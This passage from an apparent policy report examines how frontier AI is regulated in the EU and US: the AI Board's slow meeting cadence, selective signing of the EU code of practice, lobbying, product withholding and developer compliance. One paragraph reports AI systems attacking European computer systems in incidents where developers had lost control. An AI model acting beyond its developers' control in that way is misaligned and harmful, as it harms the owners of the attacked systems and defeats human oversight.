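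An auditor with access to the original records could compare the computing bill with the reported number of operations, or look for failed tests that the company left out of its summary. The AI Office could get some of these records through a formal evaluation, while the hypothetical commission would get them every year without first having to suspect a problem.

### Thirteen weeks between meetings

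The AI Board held ten meetings between 10 September 2024 and 18 November 2026, an average of one every 13 weeks. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many AI tests, and by one count, the median time between changes in its leading model is seven weeks. At that pace, the lead changes nearly twice between meetings.

The comparison exaggerates the problem a little. A new leader may be only slightly better than the last one, and a duty to report stolen weights within 72 hours suits both equally. The Board can also give a written opinion within about a week.

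Changing the law takes much longer than calling a meeting. The Digital Omnibus took nearly eight months from proposal to approval. That was unusually fast for the EU, but still long enough for the lead in frontier AI to change four or five times. The lead would change about 11 times between the New York legislature's vote on the RAISE Act in June 2025 and the law's start in January 2027.

Safety frameworks reduce the need for constant amendments, because each developer can update its own framework as fast as its models change. But each company then writes much of its own standard. Giving a regulator power to set minimum requirements, as the FRONTIER Act would, would be better if the regulator has enough staff to revise them.

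### Signing the EU code selectively

Developers can choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice and which chapters to accept. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

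A company that doesn't sign the code of practice still has to obey the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it gives up an easier way to show compliance and has to find other adequate evidence. The Commission promises to focus on whether signatories follow the code, which makes enforcement more predictable for them.

xAI's choice did little to weaken frontier safety rules, since it accepted the chapter on catastrophic and other systemic risks and avoided those on transparency and copyright. Meta's refusal matters more. The AI Office would have to judge its safety measures individually, which takes more work from a small team. If several large developers did the same, the code would stop saving the Office much time, and their threat to leave would carry weight whenever the Commission wanted to make the code stricter.

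Signatories also set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs and which meets regularly to help companies apply the code consistently. The Commission publishes the taskforce's membership and rules of procedure in a document called the Vademecum. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the taskforce discussed systemic risk and copyright, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

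Regulators often learn from such meetings that a rule is unclear or impossible to follow. But when companies and officials agree on how to apply a vague passage, their reading can become its accepted meaning. If they agreed in July on what counts as a sufficient safety test, national governments that raised the subject at the Board in November would be trying to change an established practice. The Board should at least see the taskforce's papers before companies and officials reach such an agreement.

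### Lobbying and withholding products

Developers have been more successful at softening bills than at escaping laws already in force. The amendments to New York's RAISE Act, for example, cut the maximum penalty for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million. A $3 million fine would matter little to companies with billions in revenue, although an enforcement case could still embarrass them.

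The industry also spends heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes many state AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act. But one developer, Anthropic, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports stronger AI safeguards.

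Companies can apply pressure more directly by withholding a product. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its next models that could process images in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Withholding a model gives European businesses that want the newest one a reason to complain to their own governments. The threat is most credible when the product earns little revenue there, or when the company can release it later without losing many customers.

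Threatening to withdraw a product works less well against California, where most of the leading developers are based. Withdrawing a chatbot from Californian customers would be expensive, and the block would be hard to enforce against people who travel or disguise their location.

A model can also cause harm in places where its developer doesn't offer it. According to the open letter to the European Council, AI systems attacked European computer systems this year in incidents where developers had lost control. An agent running inside an American company can do that whether or not the company sells the model in Europe, so an EU order to withdraw the model from the market would not stop the company from testing it in California.

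### Why developers often comply anyway

Large markets still give regulators considerable power. The EU has about 450 million people, and the AI Act's maximum fine grows with a company's turnover. A developer that left to avoid the rules would lose those customers to competitors that stayed. In 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. It restored access after adding privacy information and age checks to meet the regulator's demands.

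Some developers also want state rules. According to Jung, Anthropic supported SB 53 and has argued that Congress should word any preemption narrowly and settle doubtful cases in favour of the states. A company that already publishes a safety framework loses little when the law requires its rivals to publish one too.

This support mostly concerns duties that the supporters were already close to meeting, so it is weak evidence of how they would react to an order to delay a profitable model. The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic could lead to a harder test. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can go on to evaluate a model, and the company would then have to cooperate, pay a fine or go to court.
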